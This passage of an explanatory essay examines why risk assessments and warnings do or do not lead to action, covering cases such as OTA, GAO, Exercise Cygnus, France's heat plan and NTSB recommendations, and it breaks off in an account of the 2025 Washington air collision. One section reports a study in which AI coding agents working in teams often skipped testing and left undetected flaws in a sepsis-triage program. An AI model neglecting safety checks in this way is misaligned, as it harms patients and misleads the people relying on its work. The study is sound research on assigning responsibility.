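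Reports by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) rarely had a clear effect on a decision. Vary Coates wrote in The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?* that a report had an identifiable impact only "occasionally". OTA's 1983 study of lie detectors, *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing*, is one of the clearer examples of a report that did. The Reagan administration wanted to test many more federal employees to trace leaks, and the House Committee on Government Operations asked OTA whether the tests worked. OTA found some support for using them in investigations of specific crimes but very little for screening large numbers of employees. In the field studies it reviewed, the tests caught about 86% of guilty people on average and wrongly flagged about 19% of innocent ones.

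The formula for attack warnings shows why those error rates matter for screening. If one employee in a hundred is leaking, the chance that a flagged employee is the leaker is

0.01 × 0.86 / (0.01 × 0.86 + 0.99 × 0.19) ≈ 4.4%.

According to the study, about 22 of every 23 people who failed the lie detector test would be innocent. Congress temporarily blocked the administration's new rules, and in 1988 it barred most private employers from using lie detectors on their staff. Legislators cited the study, although unions and civil liberties groups had also campaigned for such a law. The committee's chairman, Jack Brooks, was a critic of the administration's plan, so his use of the study was probably strategic. Still, the study's lack of a recommendation hardly mattered, because he had a decision to make, wanted to act, and had a finding that came close to a yes-or-no answer.

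### Why Congress closed the office

Republicans won control of both chambers in the 1994 elections and promised to shrink the government, starting with Congress. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for Congress's own budget, called the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment "legislative rightsizing". Representative Amo Houghton proposed cutting the office's budget from about $22 million a year to $15 million and moving its work into the Congressional Research Service, but the plan failed. The need to save money explains why Congress made cuts, but not why it closed this office and kept the others.

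Packard admitted that OTA had done a good job but argued that other congressional agencies and the National Academies could do the same work. The Senate's appropriations committee disagreed about the Congressional Research Service. It thought the service's methods were so different from OTA's that a merger would damage the service. Other critics said OTA's reports came too late. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, complained in 2001 that they often arrived well after Congress had made its decision. If so, some reports went unused because they were late, which has little to do with who owned the decision.

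Partisanship probably mattered as well. A 1980 book on government waste had claimed that OTA's studies followed the interests of Democratic senator Edward Kennedy, and the missile defence dispute reinforced OTA's reputation for partisanship. *Science and Congress*, published by The New Atlantis and quoted by the Congressional Research Service, identifies the belief that OTA was biased as the most significant reason Republicans later opposed reviving it.

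Another explanation is that every committee could do its work without the office. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* describes new chairmen who knew little about OTA, partly because it had little direct contact with most members. Gibbons, by then the president's science adviser, remarked, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one". Bimber, as Cato Unbound quotes him, found OTA's contribution less "formalized or institutionalized" than those of its sister agencies. The Congressional Budget Office, for example, estimates the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves. Those estimates help determine whether a bill breaks the budget rules, so members have to deal with them even when they dislike them.

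OTA had faced complaints about duplication, delay and bias since the 1970s and 1980s, but it survived until the committee chairs who knew it lost their posts. The same election changed both the ruling party and the chairs, so the timing fits both partisanship and the lack of a committee that depended on OTA. The treatment of Congress's auditors is more informative. Many Republicans distrusted them too, and Congress cut their budget by about a quarter in the same period, but it did not close them. Committees would have had to replace the auditors' work. The later views of Sherwood Boehlert, a Republican who had supported OTA, are a reason not to put too much weight on any of this. According to the American Institute of Physics, he thought that in many cases Congress had sound analysis but lacked the political will to act on it.

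### Auditors who ask for an answer

Those auditors work for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which also serves Congress but addresses most of its recommendations to government departments and agencies. GAO has no authority to require them to change anything (GAO, 2014), but it does tell a particular official to do a particular thing. Its policy is to make recommendations specific, feasible and cost-effective, and to send them to people with the authority to act.

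After GAO makes a recommendation, the head of the agency has 180 days by law to send GAO and the relevant committees a written statement of what the agency has done or plans to do. The agency must also send a statement to the appropriations committees with its next request for money. GAO checks the status of each recommendation at least once a year and keeps a public database. A 2019 law also requires agencies to list each year the recommendations that have been open for more than a year. According to POGO's *Disclosing Oversight Recommendations*, an agency must give a timetable for those it accepts and a detailed justification for those it refuses. In 2023 GAO found that 20 of 24 agencies generally complied.

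Sometimes GAO recommends appointing an owner. In 2022 it found that the US Navy had no comprehensive plan for using sensors and data to predict when equipment would need repair, and had not identified an office responsible for the work. It recommended that the Navy fix both problems, and the Navy had done so by the 2025 financial year.

According to GAO's *Performance*, the implementation rate for its recommendations was 78% in the 2026 financial year, just below the target of 80%. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* for the previous year defines the rate as the share of recommendations made five years earlier that agencies have fully implemented by the end of the current year. Partly implemented recommendations do not count as implemented, so the rate leaves out some progress.

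Through 2024, GAO measured the share of its recommendations that agencies implemented within four years, and that year the rate fell to 70%. It then extended the period to five years, explaining that government problems had become more complex and that agencies continued to make progress in the fifth year. Its historical data suggested that the extra year adds about four percentage points, so the 2026 rate would be roughly 74% on the four-year measure. That is higher than in 2024 but near the bottom of the 73 to 79% range that GAO reported for 2015 to 2020.

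GAO's 78% implementation rate may also partly reflect how easy its recommendations are. Suppose 80 out of 100 recommendations are for simple changes, such as updating a manual, and agencies implement 90% of them. The other 20 are for difficult reforms, and agencies implement 30%. Agencies would then implement 72 + 6 = 78 recommendations, even though most of the difficult reforms would remain undone. Auditors who want a high rate, or who simply want their recommendations to be feasible, will tend to recommend more simple changes.

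Paul (2026), in *Understanding Why Federal Oversight Recommendations Stay Open*, reports that clear recommendations are easier to close and that many others take years because the underlying problem is hard. Agencies seem to be slow to implement the recommendations that GAO considers most important. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) records that the Department of Homeland Security implemented five of 39 in a little over a year, and that the Department of Defense implemented 17 of 79. These figures are not comparable with the overall implementation rate, because GAO gives priority status only to recommendations that are still open, and the agencies had much less than five years to act.

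Agencies can also take years to act on a recommendation. In 2016 GAO recommended minimum opening hours for student loan call centres, after borrowers in the Pacific time zone had trouble getting through, but the Department of Education did not set a standard until October 2024. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Can Congress Improve GAO's Performance?* proposes setting a target date for each recommendation and having GAO count extreme lateness as failure. A written reply does not prevent such delays. Paul found that some agencies formally accept recommendations without any plan for carrying them out, which makes a rejected finding look like an accepted one.

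GAO also makes recommendations to Congress, which has no comparable duty to reply. According to FEDmanager's *GAO*, it has made more than 1,150 of these since 2000, and nearly a quarter were unresolved in April 2026. Agencies, which must respond, resolve about the same share, but the two rates are not directly comparable. Some of the recommendations to Congress have had 26 years to take effect, against five for those to agencies, and a recommendation can be resolved without Congress adopting it. For 103 of the 277 still open in February 2026, GAO found that members had introduced bills in the current or previous Congress that would have at least partly addressed them. Somebody had evidently read those findings and wanted to act on them, but lacked the votes or the time.

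### Technology assessment after OTA

GAO took over some of OTA's work. It ran a trial study of biometric border controls in 2002 and had completed 16 technology assessments by 2019. That year it set up a dedicated science and technology team, which it planned to expand from 49 analysts to 140. The team's recent subjects include city technologies such as licence plate readers and new methods of building houses. It also writes two-page explainers and audits federal research programmes.

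The Government Accountability Office's technology assessments usually end with policy options, much as the Office of Technology Assessment's did. The Government Accountability Office therefore now produces two kinds of findings that carry very different obligations.

| | OTA assessment | GAO audit recommendation | GAO technology assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main addressee | The committee that asked for it | The head of a named agency | Congress and other policymakers |
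| What it proposes | Several options | A specific action | Usually several options |
| Duty to reply | None | Written statement within 180 days | None |
| Later checks | None required | At least once a year while open | No recommendation to track |

Comparing how often people act on GAO's audits and on its technology assessments could help isolate the effect of a named addressee and a duty to reply. The comparison would be imperfect because audits examine existing programmes, while assessments often deal with technologies whose effects are still uncertain. Washington Monthly suggests that GAO's new team will grow if committees begin to rely on its expertise, which they never did with OTA as much as with its sister agencies.

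Congress never repealed the 1972 act that established OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it. The House voted in 2019 to provide $6 million, but the final 2020 budget included no money for it. Congress had asked the National Academy of Public Administration to study the legislature's need for scientific advice, and the academy recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and creating a small office for a congressional science adviser. More recent reformers have concentrated on GAO. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Reforming GAO for the Twenty-First Century*, which draws on figures from December 2025, criticises GAO's declining results and habit of hedging. Congressional staff joke that its typical conclusion is "progress made, challenges remain", which leaves them to search the footnotes for the problem.

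### European parliaments and the meaning of impact

Several European parliaments set up their own offices in the 1980s and early 1990s, and some involved legislators more in the work. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology writes short, neutral briefings and is the closest to OTA in spirit. In Germany, the Bundestag's research committee commissions studies from an institute in Karlsruhe and formally accepts the reports. Each report then becomes a parliamentary paper that other committees can take up. Acceptance puts the report on a committee's agenda, though it does not commit members to any policy.

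The French parliament's technology assessment office, created in 1983, is made up of deputies and senators, who lead the studies themselves with help from experts and can make recommendations. In 1990, after local protests had forced the government to suspend its search for a place to bury nuclear waste, the office gave the problem to Christian Bataille, a Socialist deputy. He reported that December and then steered a bill through the National Assembly. The law, passed in December 1991, ordered fifteen years of research into three ways of handling the waste before parliament would return to the question.

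Bataille could act on his own finding, which no OTA analyst could do. But the government also badly needed a way out of the dispute, and the law was easier to pass because it postponed the hardest choice for fifteen years. The French arrangement also reduces independence, since politicians who write an assessment may favour conclusions they can get through parliament.

European practitioners have also argued about what should count as success. In 2004 TAMI, a project on the methods and impact of technology assessment funded by the European Commission, published a classification with three kinds of impact: raising knowledge, forming attitudes and opinions, and initiating action. It divided each by whether the effect concerned the technology, society or policy, giving nine categories. A report could have an impact by clarifying the sides in a conflict or starting a public debate, as well as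 by leading to a new law.

Judging a report by whether it raises anyone's knowledge is fair for offices whose purpose is partly to improve debate. The Danish Board of Technology was known for conferences where panels of ordinary citizens questioned experts and wrote their own conclusions. But the standard is generous for a body that has to defend its budget, because nearly any report that people read will meet it. Meeting that standard did not protect the Danish board's state funding, which the government withdrew in 2011.

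The three kinds of impact, on knowledge, opinion and action, can help show why a risk assessment went unused. If legislators never learned of the hazard, the office needs to reach them sooner or write more clearly. If they learned of it but were unconvinced, the evidence or their trust in its source may be at fault. If they were convinced but nobody introduced a bill, another study will probably not help, and the office should look for a member or committee with a reason to take up the issue.

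## Public health warnings and shared responsibility

Unlike a report requested by a committee of Congress, a public health warning rarely has a recipient that is clearly responsible for dealing with it. News that a dangerous disease is spreading goes to health ministries, hospitals, border officials, local councils and the treasury that would have to pay for a response. Warning all of them can make a response less likely, even if everyone believes the warning, because each can leave the work to the others. Wide circulation still seems the safest course because each recipient can do something useful.

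### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses a game that captures this problem. Suppose n bodies receive the same warning. If at least one acts, all get a benefit b. Each body that acts loses c, which is smaller than b. Each must choose without knowing what the others will do.

A body that acts gets b − c for certain. A body that waits gets b, unless all the others wait too, in which case it gets nothing. If q is the probability that any one body waits, waiting is worth b × (1 − q^(n−1)) on average. If everyone were sure to act, each would do better by leaving it to the rest, and if everyone were sure to wait, each would do better by stepping in. So when all the bodies behave alike, the only stable outcome is the one where acting and waiting are worth the same:

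b − c = b × (1 − q^(n−1)), which gives q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

The chance that all n of them wait is q multiplied by itself n times:

q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

The table gives the results when acting costs a fifth of the benefit.

| Bodies warned | Chance that a given body acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

A sole owner always acts, because the benefit b is larger than the cost c. As more bodies are added, the chance that nobody acts rises towards a limit of 20%, the ratio of cost to benefit. Most of the increase therefore comes from the first few extra recipients. The bodies also gain nothing on average from being able to rely on one another, since each ends up with b − c, the same as if it always acted.

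The same ceiling means the model cannot explain every case of diffused responsibility. Adding two suspected terrorists to a watchlist in 2000 would have taken the CIA almost no effort. If the burden of acting is 1% of the benefit, the model predicts that even with ten officers, the chance that nobody acts is less than 1%. A better explanation is that the officers did not think the job was theirs.

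Real institutions also break most of the model's assumptions. They differ in what they stand to lose, they may not believe the warning, and one of them acting may not be enough. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) finds that inaction still becomes more likely in larger groups when several bodies volunteer but only one has to do the work. If volunteers can share the burden, however, a larger group may be more likely to act. Institutions can also usually watch each other. *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) shows that the players then have to decide how long to wait for somebody else to go first, and the delay harms everyone.

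The game has n other stable outcomes, one for each body that could act while the rest rely on it. The bodies must agree on which one will act, and naming an owner settles that. It also lets the others stop worrying, which is dangerous if the owner is unreliable. With five bodies and no owner, somebody acts 87% of the time. An owner that acts only 60% of the time, perhaps because it lacks a budget, leaves the group worse off than having no owner.

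The volunteer's dilemma differs from the cost-loss example, where the department would not have acted even if it had been alone, because it would bear too little of the loss. In the volunteer's dilemma, each body would act if it were alone, so telling one of them that it is responsible may be enough.

### Bystanders and teams of AI agents

In the best-known experiment on this kind of waiting, from 1968, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané put students in separate rooms to talk over an intercom. One of the voices, a recording, seemed to have a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85% of the students who thought nobody else could hear went for help, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

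These figures describe individuals, but a victim needs only one person to come. If five listeners each had a 31% chance of going for help and decided independently, the chance that none would go is 0.69^5, or about 16%, close to the 15% of lone listeners who failed to go. So the experiment shows a large effect on each person's sense of responsibility but almost none on the victim's chance of getting help in time.

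Later studies of security camera footage are more encouraging still. In 2020 Richard Philpot and colleagues published an analysis of 219 public conflicts filmed in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and somebody was more likely to intervene when more people were present. Unlike the students on the intercom, bystanders in a street can see the victim and each other, and someone who steps in can expect others to join. An office that receives a written warning about a possible epidemic is probably more like the students, because the harm is out of sight and it has little idea what the other recipients are doing. However, it has weeks in which to call them and find out.

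*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested different ways of assigning responsibility in teams of AI agents, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, either a single agent or a team of nine had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but it was impossible to do both. In the team, a manager agent divided the program into eight parts and gave one to each coder agent.

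With three of the models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 35 to 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. With the other two, the gap was about 5 points or less. The transcripts showed that agents in teams less often ran the finished program on real data, less often discovered that it was missing patients, and less often tried to fix the problem once they had discovered it. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap.

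In the experiment, telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for the whole program's safety did not close the gap. Neither did telling them to refer concerns to the manager, who could not edit the code. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points on average compared with an ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to about 32 points and made it more consistent across models.

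Unlike most inquiries into disasters, the experiment could vary who was responsible while keeping the task the same. But its second programming task, a news recommender, gave weaker support. Teams again did worse on safety, but diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. In the task involving patients, a higher safety score also meant treating more of them at greater cost, so the safety lead brought the team's trade-off closer to a single agent's but didn't improve the program in every respect. An institution would also have to let a safety lead do the job, which is harder. The agents had no budgets or careers to protect, and their lead could rewrite a colleague's file without making enemies, whereas in a government someone has to give up power for a safety lead to have it.

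### Exercise Cygnus

Governments rehearse pandemics to find out what would go wrong, and the resulting reports are risk assessments. *Module 1*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (Hallett, 2024), traces in detail what became of one such assessment, from Exercise Cygnus. In October 2016, more than 950 people from British government departments, the health service, local bodies and prisons spent three days acting out the seventh week of a flu pandemic that was affecting up to half the population. *Module 1* quotes the exercise's main finding, that the country's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". The exercise also produced 22 detailed lessons, on matters such as the lack of spare capacity in hospitals and social care.

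The exercise did get the attention of people with power. In February 2017 the prime minister, Theresa May, told a committee of the National Security Council that pandemic flu was the greatest risk the country faced. According to the minutes, nobody mentioned the finding that the country could not cope with a severe one. The committee asked for more work, including on whether people in non-essential jobs should stay at home and on more radical ways to control transmission.

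A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board took on the work in March. It had one chair from the Department of Health and another from the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of the government, and it reported to the committee through two ministers. Its work plan omitted measures to control transmission. That August, the official in charge of civil emergency planning wrote that the health department had not committed enough resources to the programme. The committee did not meet again after February 2017. The board missed its deadline of early 2018 and did not meet for a year from November 2018.

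Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him because he believed there was "a resourced structure to make it happen". In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. The board had finished a draft emergency law and some of the work on managing large numbers of deaths.

Officials in Wales seem to have decided to do nothing until the board updated the 2011 national flu strategy, which it never did. Local councils could not easily start on their own, because the Local Government Association obtained the Cygnus report only after another body had gone to court in 2020. No institution had clear responsibility for mass testing either. Duncan Selbie, the head of Public Health England, testified that his agency's job was to develop a test and pass it to laboratories, and that nobody had ever planned for the agency to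 test the population. Hancock blamed the same agency for refusing to use private laboratories.

The main rival explanation is a shortage of staff. From 2018 the government moved officials from pandemic planning to Operation Yellowhammer, its preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. Hallett accepts that this caused delay, but concludes that the board would have missed its deadline anyway. Ministers also argued that Yellowhammer helped, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra people and could redeploy them in 2020. The staff shortage and the shared responsibility probably both contributed. The Cabinet Office and the health department each had more urgent work, and because they ran the board together, neither had to answer alone for letting it lapse.

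Britain could have completed all 22 lessons from Cygnus and still had no system for mass testing and contact tracing. The exercise began in the seventh week of a flu pandemic, so it did not test how to stop a virus from spreading at the start.

### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a similar series of exercises in 2019, called Crimson Contagion. It held a session for its own staff in January, one for Chicago and Illinois in April and a seminar for federal agencies in May (City of Chicago, 2019). States, companies and charities took part in a four-day exercise in August. In the scenario, tourists carried a new flu out of China, 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died.

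HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) found that participants could not agree on which federal agency was in charge and that states did not know how to request supplies. Its first findings concern legal authorities and funding. HHS was responsible for leading the response to a pandemic, but only Congress could pass laws and appropriate money, so Congress would have had to act on much of what the department had found.

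HuffPost, summarising an investigation by The New York Times, reports that the Trump administration did little about many of the exercise's lessons. The White House replied that it had issued an order to improve flu vaccines. The criticism is a little unfair, because few governments could have rewritten their emergency laws in five and a half months. The exercise ended on 16 August 2019, a draft report followed in October, and the final version is dated January 2020, when the new coronavirus was already spreading.

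Still, the confusion over leadership recurred almost at once. The National Security Council coordinated the response to the coronavirus from 14 to 29 January 2020, and HHS then led it through a White House task force until 26 February (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, 2022). The vice-president then took over the task force, and in March the Federal Emergency Management Agency took charge of operations. The exercise had predicted this problem, and settling who would lead at each stage would have cost less than most of the other remedies.

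### The World Health Organization's declaration

On 30 January 2020 the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the outbreak a public health emergency of international concern, then the highest level of alarm in international health law. A week earlier, his expert advisers had been divided over whether to recommend this. When he made the declaration, there were still fewer than a hundred known cases outside China, and the advisers thought that countries could interrupt the spread by finding cases early, isolating them and tracing their contacts.

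The declaration went to every member state at once, but the recommendations that accompany one are non-binding under international law. A government that did nothing did not have to explain why to WHO. Governments had to justify their response only if it went further than WHO advised and significantly disrupted international travel or trade, in which case they had to report the measure within 48 hours and give their health reasons.

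In 2021 an independent panel that WHO had set up to review the response called February 2020 a lost month, because so many governments had waited to see what would happen. The volunteer's dilemma explains little of this, because no country could contain the virus for all the others after it had spread, and each government mainly protected its own population. Governments also had very different means of acting. South Korea, which had suffered a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, quickly expanded testing and contact tracing. British officials had paused their own study of East Asian quarantine methods to make room for other work. Both countries received the same declaration, so its wording and legal force cannot explain why they responded differently. Recent experience and a system ready for use are better explanations.

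Britain ordered people to stay at home on 23 March, 53 days after the declaration. NEN's *COVID verdict* reports that the inquiry's second report, in November 2025, found that the response of the UK's four governments was often "too little, too late". The inquiry also found that Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had relied too much on the UK government to take the lead. So within one country, some governments probably did wait for others to act. In its reply, the UK Government (2026) acknowledged that its predecessor had responded too slowly.

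### One lead department or two

The British government assigns each major risk to a "lead government department", which must plan for it and manage the response, so the risk of a pandemic formally had an owner, the health department. Hallett concluded that this model was fundamentally unsuited to emergencies that affect the whole country at once. The health department was answerable for the risk but had authority over only some of the measures that would reduce it. It needed the Home Office to set up screening at the border, and the Treasury to support people who stayed at home and their employers. Those departments could reasonably object, and the health department had no power to settle the dispute.

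She recommended abolishing the model for such emergencies and putting the Cabinet Office in charge of preparing for them, because it has the prime minister's authority. The government's own review in 2022 had described the model as stalling in unfamiliar crises. It found that "at times departments are reluctant to take responsibility" and that at other times the Cabinet Office was reluctant to give it up.

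In January 2025, the government said it broadly agreed with Hallett's recommendations, but it kept the lead department model and gave the Cabinet Office a larger role alongside it (UK Government, 2025). Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* called this a rejection. The government argued that departments that handle a subject daily have the expertise and contacts to plan for it, and that duplicating their work at the centre would cause confusion. The record after Cygnus gives this argument some support, because the Cabinet Office's emergency planners set pandemic work aside to prepare for leaving the European Union. Moving the whole job to them would not necessarily have protected it.

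As of July 2025, the Cabinet Office "co-leads each whole-system risk", according to its *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025). This arrangement is weak because it resembles an earlier one, in which the Cabinet Office and the health department jointly led the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board. One improvement is that a standing committee of ministers has overseen preparations since July 2024 and can settle disputes between departments. Another is that the Cabinet Office has written a plan for each catastrophic risk, with indicative thresholds for taking over the response. But these thresholds apply once an emergency has begun, and the prime minister may still decide whether the Cabinet Office takes over. Departments still share responsibility for preparation between emergencies, which lapsed after 2017.

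Hallett also wanted governments to publish a report within three months of every exercise and, within six months, a plan stating which body would take each step. These requirements would have made it much harder to lose the lessons of Cygnus. In November 2025 the government opened a public dashboard, described in the UK Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry Implementation Dashboard* (2025), which shows how many of the inquiry's recommendations it has closed. The government has not always done what the inquiry asked before closing a recommendation. For example, it closed the recommendation for a single ministerial committee even though the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster chairs it, rather than the prime minister or deputy prime minister as Hallett wanted. The Scottish Government's July progress update, *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026), reported that some recommendations were still outstanding.

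### France's heat plan

France had no national plan for heat waves when one struck in August 2003. *How emergency departments might alert for prehospital heat-related excess mortality?* reports that daily excess deaths rose from 300 on 4 August to about 2,000 on 12 August. By 20 August the heat had killed around 14,800 people, many of them old and living alone or in nursing homes.

The following year the health ministry introduced a plan that tied specific actions to the weather forecast. Experts set temperature thresholds for each part of the country in advance. In Paris they were 31°C by day and 21°C by night, averaged over three days. When the forecast passes the thresholds, the prefect, who represents the state locally, can activate the plan. Town halls then contact elderly and disabled people who have put their names on a register, nursing homes move residents into a cooled room, and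 hospitals prepare for more patients.

Under the plan, many bodies still receive the same warning, but each has a separate job. If a town hall does not telephone the people on its register, its staff have no reason to think that the hospital will. The plan replaces a volunteer's dilemma, in which each body can wait for another to act, with small tasks that each belong to one body. It also settles in advance how hot it must be before they act.

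The first serious test came in July 2006. *Quantification of the heat wave effect on mortality in nine French cities* cites a national model which predicted 6,452 excess deaths if people had been as vulnerable as they were before 2003. About 2,100 occurred, roughly 4,400 fewer. Since the model accounted for temperature, this difference is more informative than a simple comparison of the two summers, which would mislead because the heat in 2006 was less intense. *Assessment of the Impact of the 2003 and 2006 Heat Waves*, a study of French cattle, found that their excess mortality also fell, from 24% to 12%, even though the public health warnings were meant for people.

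The 4,400 figure does not isolate the plan's effect, because after 2003 people also knew that heat could kill, families checked on elderly relatives, and nursing homes installed air conditioning. The study of nine cities stated that the plan's own effect was still to be determined. The prediction is also uncertain, because models of this kind can be very inaccurate in extreme heat. In *Quantifying the contributions of climate change and adaptation to mortality*, Callahan, Trok and colleagues (2025) fitted a standard model to French data from 1980 to 2002. It predicted only 7,222 deaths for August 2003, when almost 16,000 had occurred. A version that allowed for the extra strain of consecutive hot days came much closer.

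There is good evidence that the improvement lasted. Callahan and colleagues estimate that before 2003, two consecutive days at 30°C raised deaths by 136% compared with two days at 20°C, while in data from 2004 to 2019 the increase was 46%. They calculate that the 2003 heat wave would have killed about 3,900 people if France had already made these changes, a reduction of about 74%. This estimate also includes the effects of both the plan and everything else that changed. To separate them, researchers would need to compare places just above and just below the threshold, where the weather is nearly the same but only some town halls are making the calls.

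Even if the plan deserves most of the credit, heat is a favourable case for this method. Forecasters can predict a heat wave several days ahead, dangerous summers are frequent enough for officials to practise, and a false alarm means only some telephone calls and a few days of extra staff. The cost-loss rule therefore favours a low threshold. A false alarm that closes a border or a country's schools costs far more, so a government is much less likely to act automatically when a number crosses a threshold, and someone still needs the authority to give the order.

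## Legal duties to consider, to answer and to stop

In France, the prefect can choose not to activate the heat plan even when a forecast passes the plan's thresholds. Some laws leave decision-makers less freedom by requiring an agency to consider a finding before deciding, to answer it in writing, or to refrain from acting unless the finding is favourable. The table compares four such procedures.

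| | Environmental impact statement (US) | Transport safety recommendation (US) | Coroner's report (England and Wales) | Wildlife agency's opinion (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | The agency that wants to build, fund or approve the project | The National Transportation Safety Board | The coroner investigating a death | One of two federal wildlife agencies |
| Who receives it | The same agency, and the public | Whoever is best able to act | Whoever may have the power to act | The agency planning the project |
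| What the law requires | Considering the effects before deciding | A reply from the transport secretary within 90 days | A reply within 56 days | Not jeopardising a protected species |
| What follows a refusal | The project goes ahead | The board publishes the refusal | The Chief Coroner names those who never reply | A court can halt the project, unless a committee exempts it |

### Impact statements and the duty to consider

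The National Environmental Policy Act, signed in 1970, applies when a US federal agency plans to build, fund or approve a project. If the project could significantly affect the environment, the agency publishes a draft impact statement, takes comments, publishes a final version and records its decision. The statement must describe the significant effects and identify feasible alternatives that would reduce them, according to the Supreme Court opinion excerpted in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*.

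The agency that writes the statement, or supervises whoever does, is also its main intended reader. Opponents can sue if they think the statement left something out. A judge who agrees can send it back for more work but cannot rule that the project is a bad idea.

In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that the National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to discuss ways of reducing environmental harm but not to adopt them. The Forest Service had decided to permit a ski resort in a national forest in Washington State, and opponents objected that its environmental impact statement lacked a complete plan for protecting the local mule deer. The court wrote that the Act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Under the Act, the Forest Service could have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the entire herd.

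In terms of the cost-loss rule, an impact statement improves an agency's estimate of the harm without changing how much of the harm the agency bears. A highway department that knows its road will destroy a wetland still gets the road, while other people bear the loss. Statements do change some projects, because preparing them can reveal a less damaging route and publishing them gives outsiders something to object to. But an agency that wants to go ahead anyway only has to show that it considered the harm.

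In May 2025 the Supreme Court reduced what an agency must show under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). The case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) records that the justices ruled 8–0 for the Surface Transportation Board, which had authorised the line, holding that the lower court had failed to give the board the substantial deference NEPA requires. Linklaters' *SCOTUS Unanimously Limits Judicial Review and Narrows the Scope of NEPA* explains that courts should not micromanage an agency's choices about scope, alternatives and detail if they fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness". Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* notes that even a faulty environmental impact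 statement does not always lead a court to suspend the approval.

The court also held that the board did not have to study the drilling and refining that the railway might encourage, since those were separate projects. Perkins Coie connects this to an earlier ruling that agencies need not analyse effects they have no authority to prevent. That limit makes some sense, because it gives each finding an owner who could act on it. But a harm spread across several agencies may get no full assessment from any of them.

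In 2025 the White House loosened the duty further when its Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the regulations that told every agency how to carry out the National Environmental Policy Act. Each agency now relies on its own procedures, but the statute still requires impact statements for major projects.

### The transport board and the duty to answer

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents and makes recommendations, but it cannot order anyone to act. It addresses each recommendation to "the entity best able to act on a problem", according to its *Safety Recommendations Data Field Descriptions*.

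The law then puts a duty on one recipient, the secretary of transportation, whose department includes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and most other transport regulators. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* requires the secretary to reply formally within 90 days and say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation. The secretary must give a timetable for anything the department adopts and detailed reasons for anything it refuses. The NTSB publishes both the recommendation and the reply. For recommendations about airlines, the secretary must also report to Congress every year on refusals and unfinished work.

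Most recipients of NTSB recommendations do what the board asks, by its own count. *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (NTSB, 2009) gives a rate between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. The rates vary so little that they are probably cumulative since the board's founding, in which case one bad year would barely change them.

The figures for a single year are more mixed. NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists 113 recommendations closed with acceptable responses and 12 with unacceptable ones, a success rate of about 90%. Among recommendations to the transport department's agencies and the Coast Guard, 36 were closed with acceptable responses and 7 with unacceptable ones. For the FAA alone, the figures were 9 and 6. Another 197 recommendations to the department, its agencies and the Coast Guard remained open with responses the board considered unacceptable,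 including 62 to the road safety regulator and 60 to the FAA.

A success rate based on closed cases therefore depends partly on when the board gives up. In NTSB's *Status Explanation*, the open, unacceptable category covers recipients who the board thinks should reconsider and those who are acting too slowly. The 197 open cases do not enter the success rate until someone closes them, but they built up over many years, so it would be unfair to count them all as failures of 2025.

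Three of the FAA's refusals followed the 2018 crash of a sightseeing helicopter in New York's East River, in which five passengers drowned. The flight had operated under less strict rules meant for aerial photography. The NTSB asked the FAA to define aerial photography narrowly, give its inspectors guidance on such flights, and put all air tours with powered aircraft under one set of standards. The FAA replied that its flexible interpretation was in the best interest of safety and that it had extended other safety requirements to tour operators. The NTSB disagreed and closed all three recommendations in 2025. A 2024 law requires the NTSB to list such refusals in its annual report, so anyone can now read both arguments together.

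### The collision over Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with a regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the Potomac River that ran beneath the approach to runway 33. Even a helicopter flying correctly over the east bank, at the maximum height of 200 feet, would pass only about 75 feet below a landing jet.

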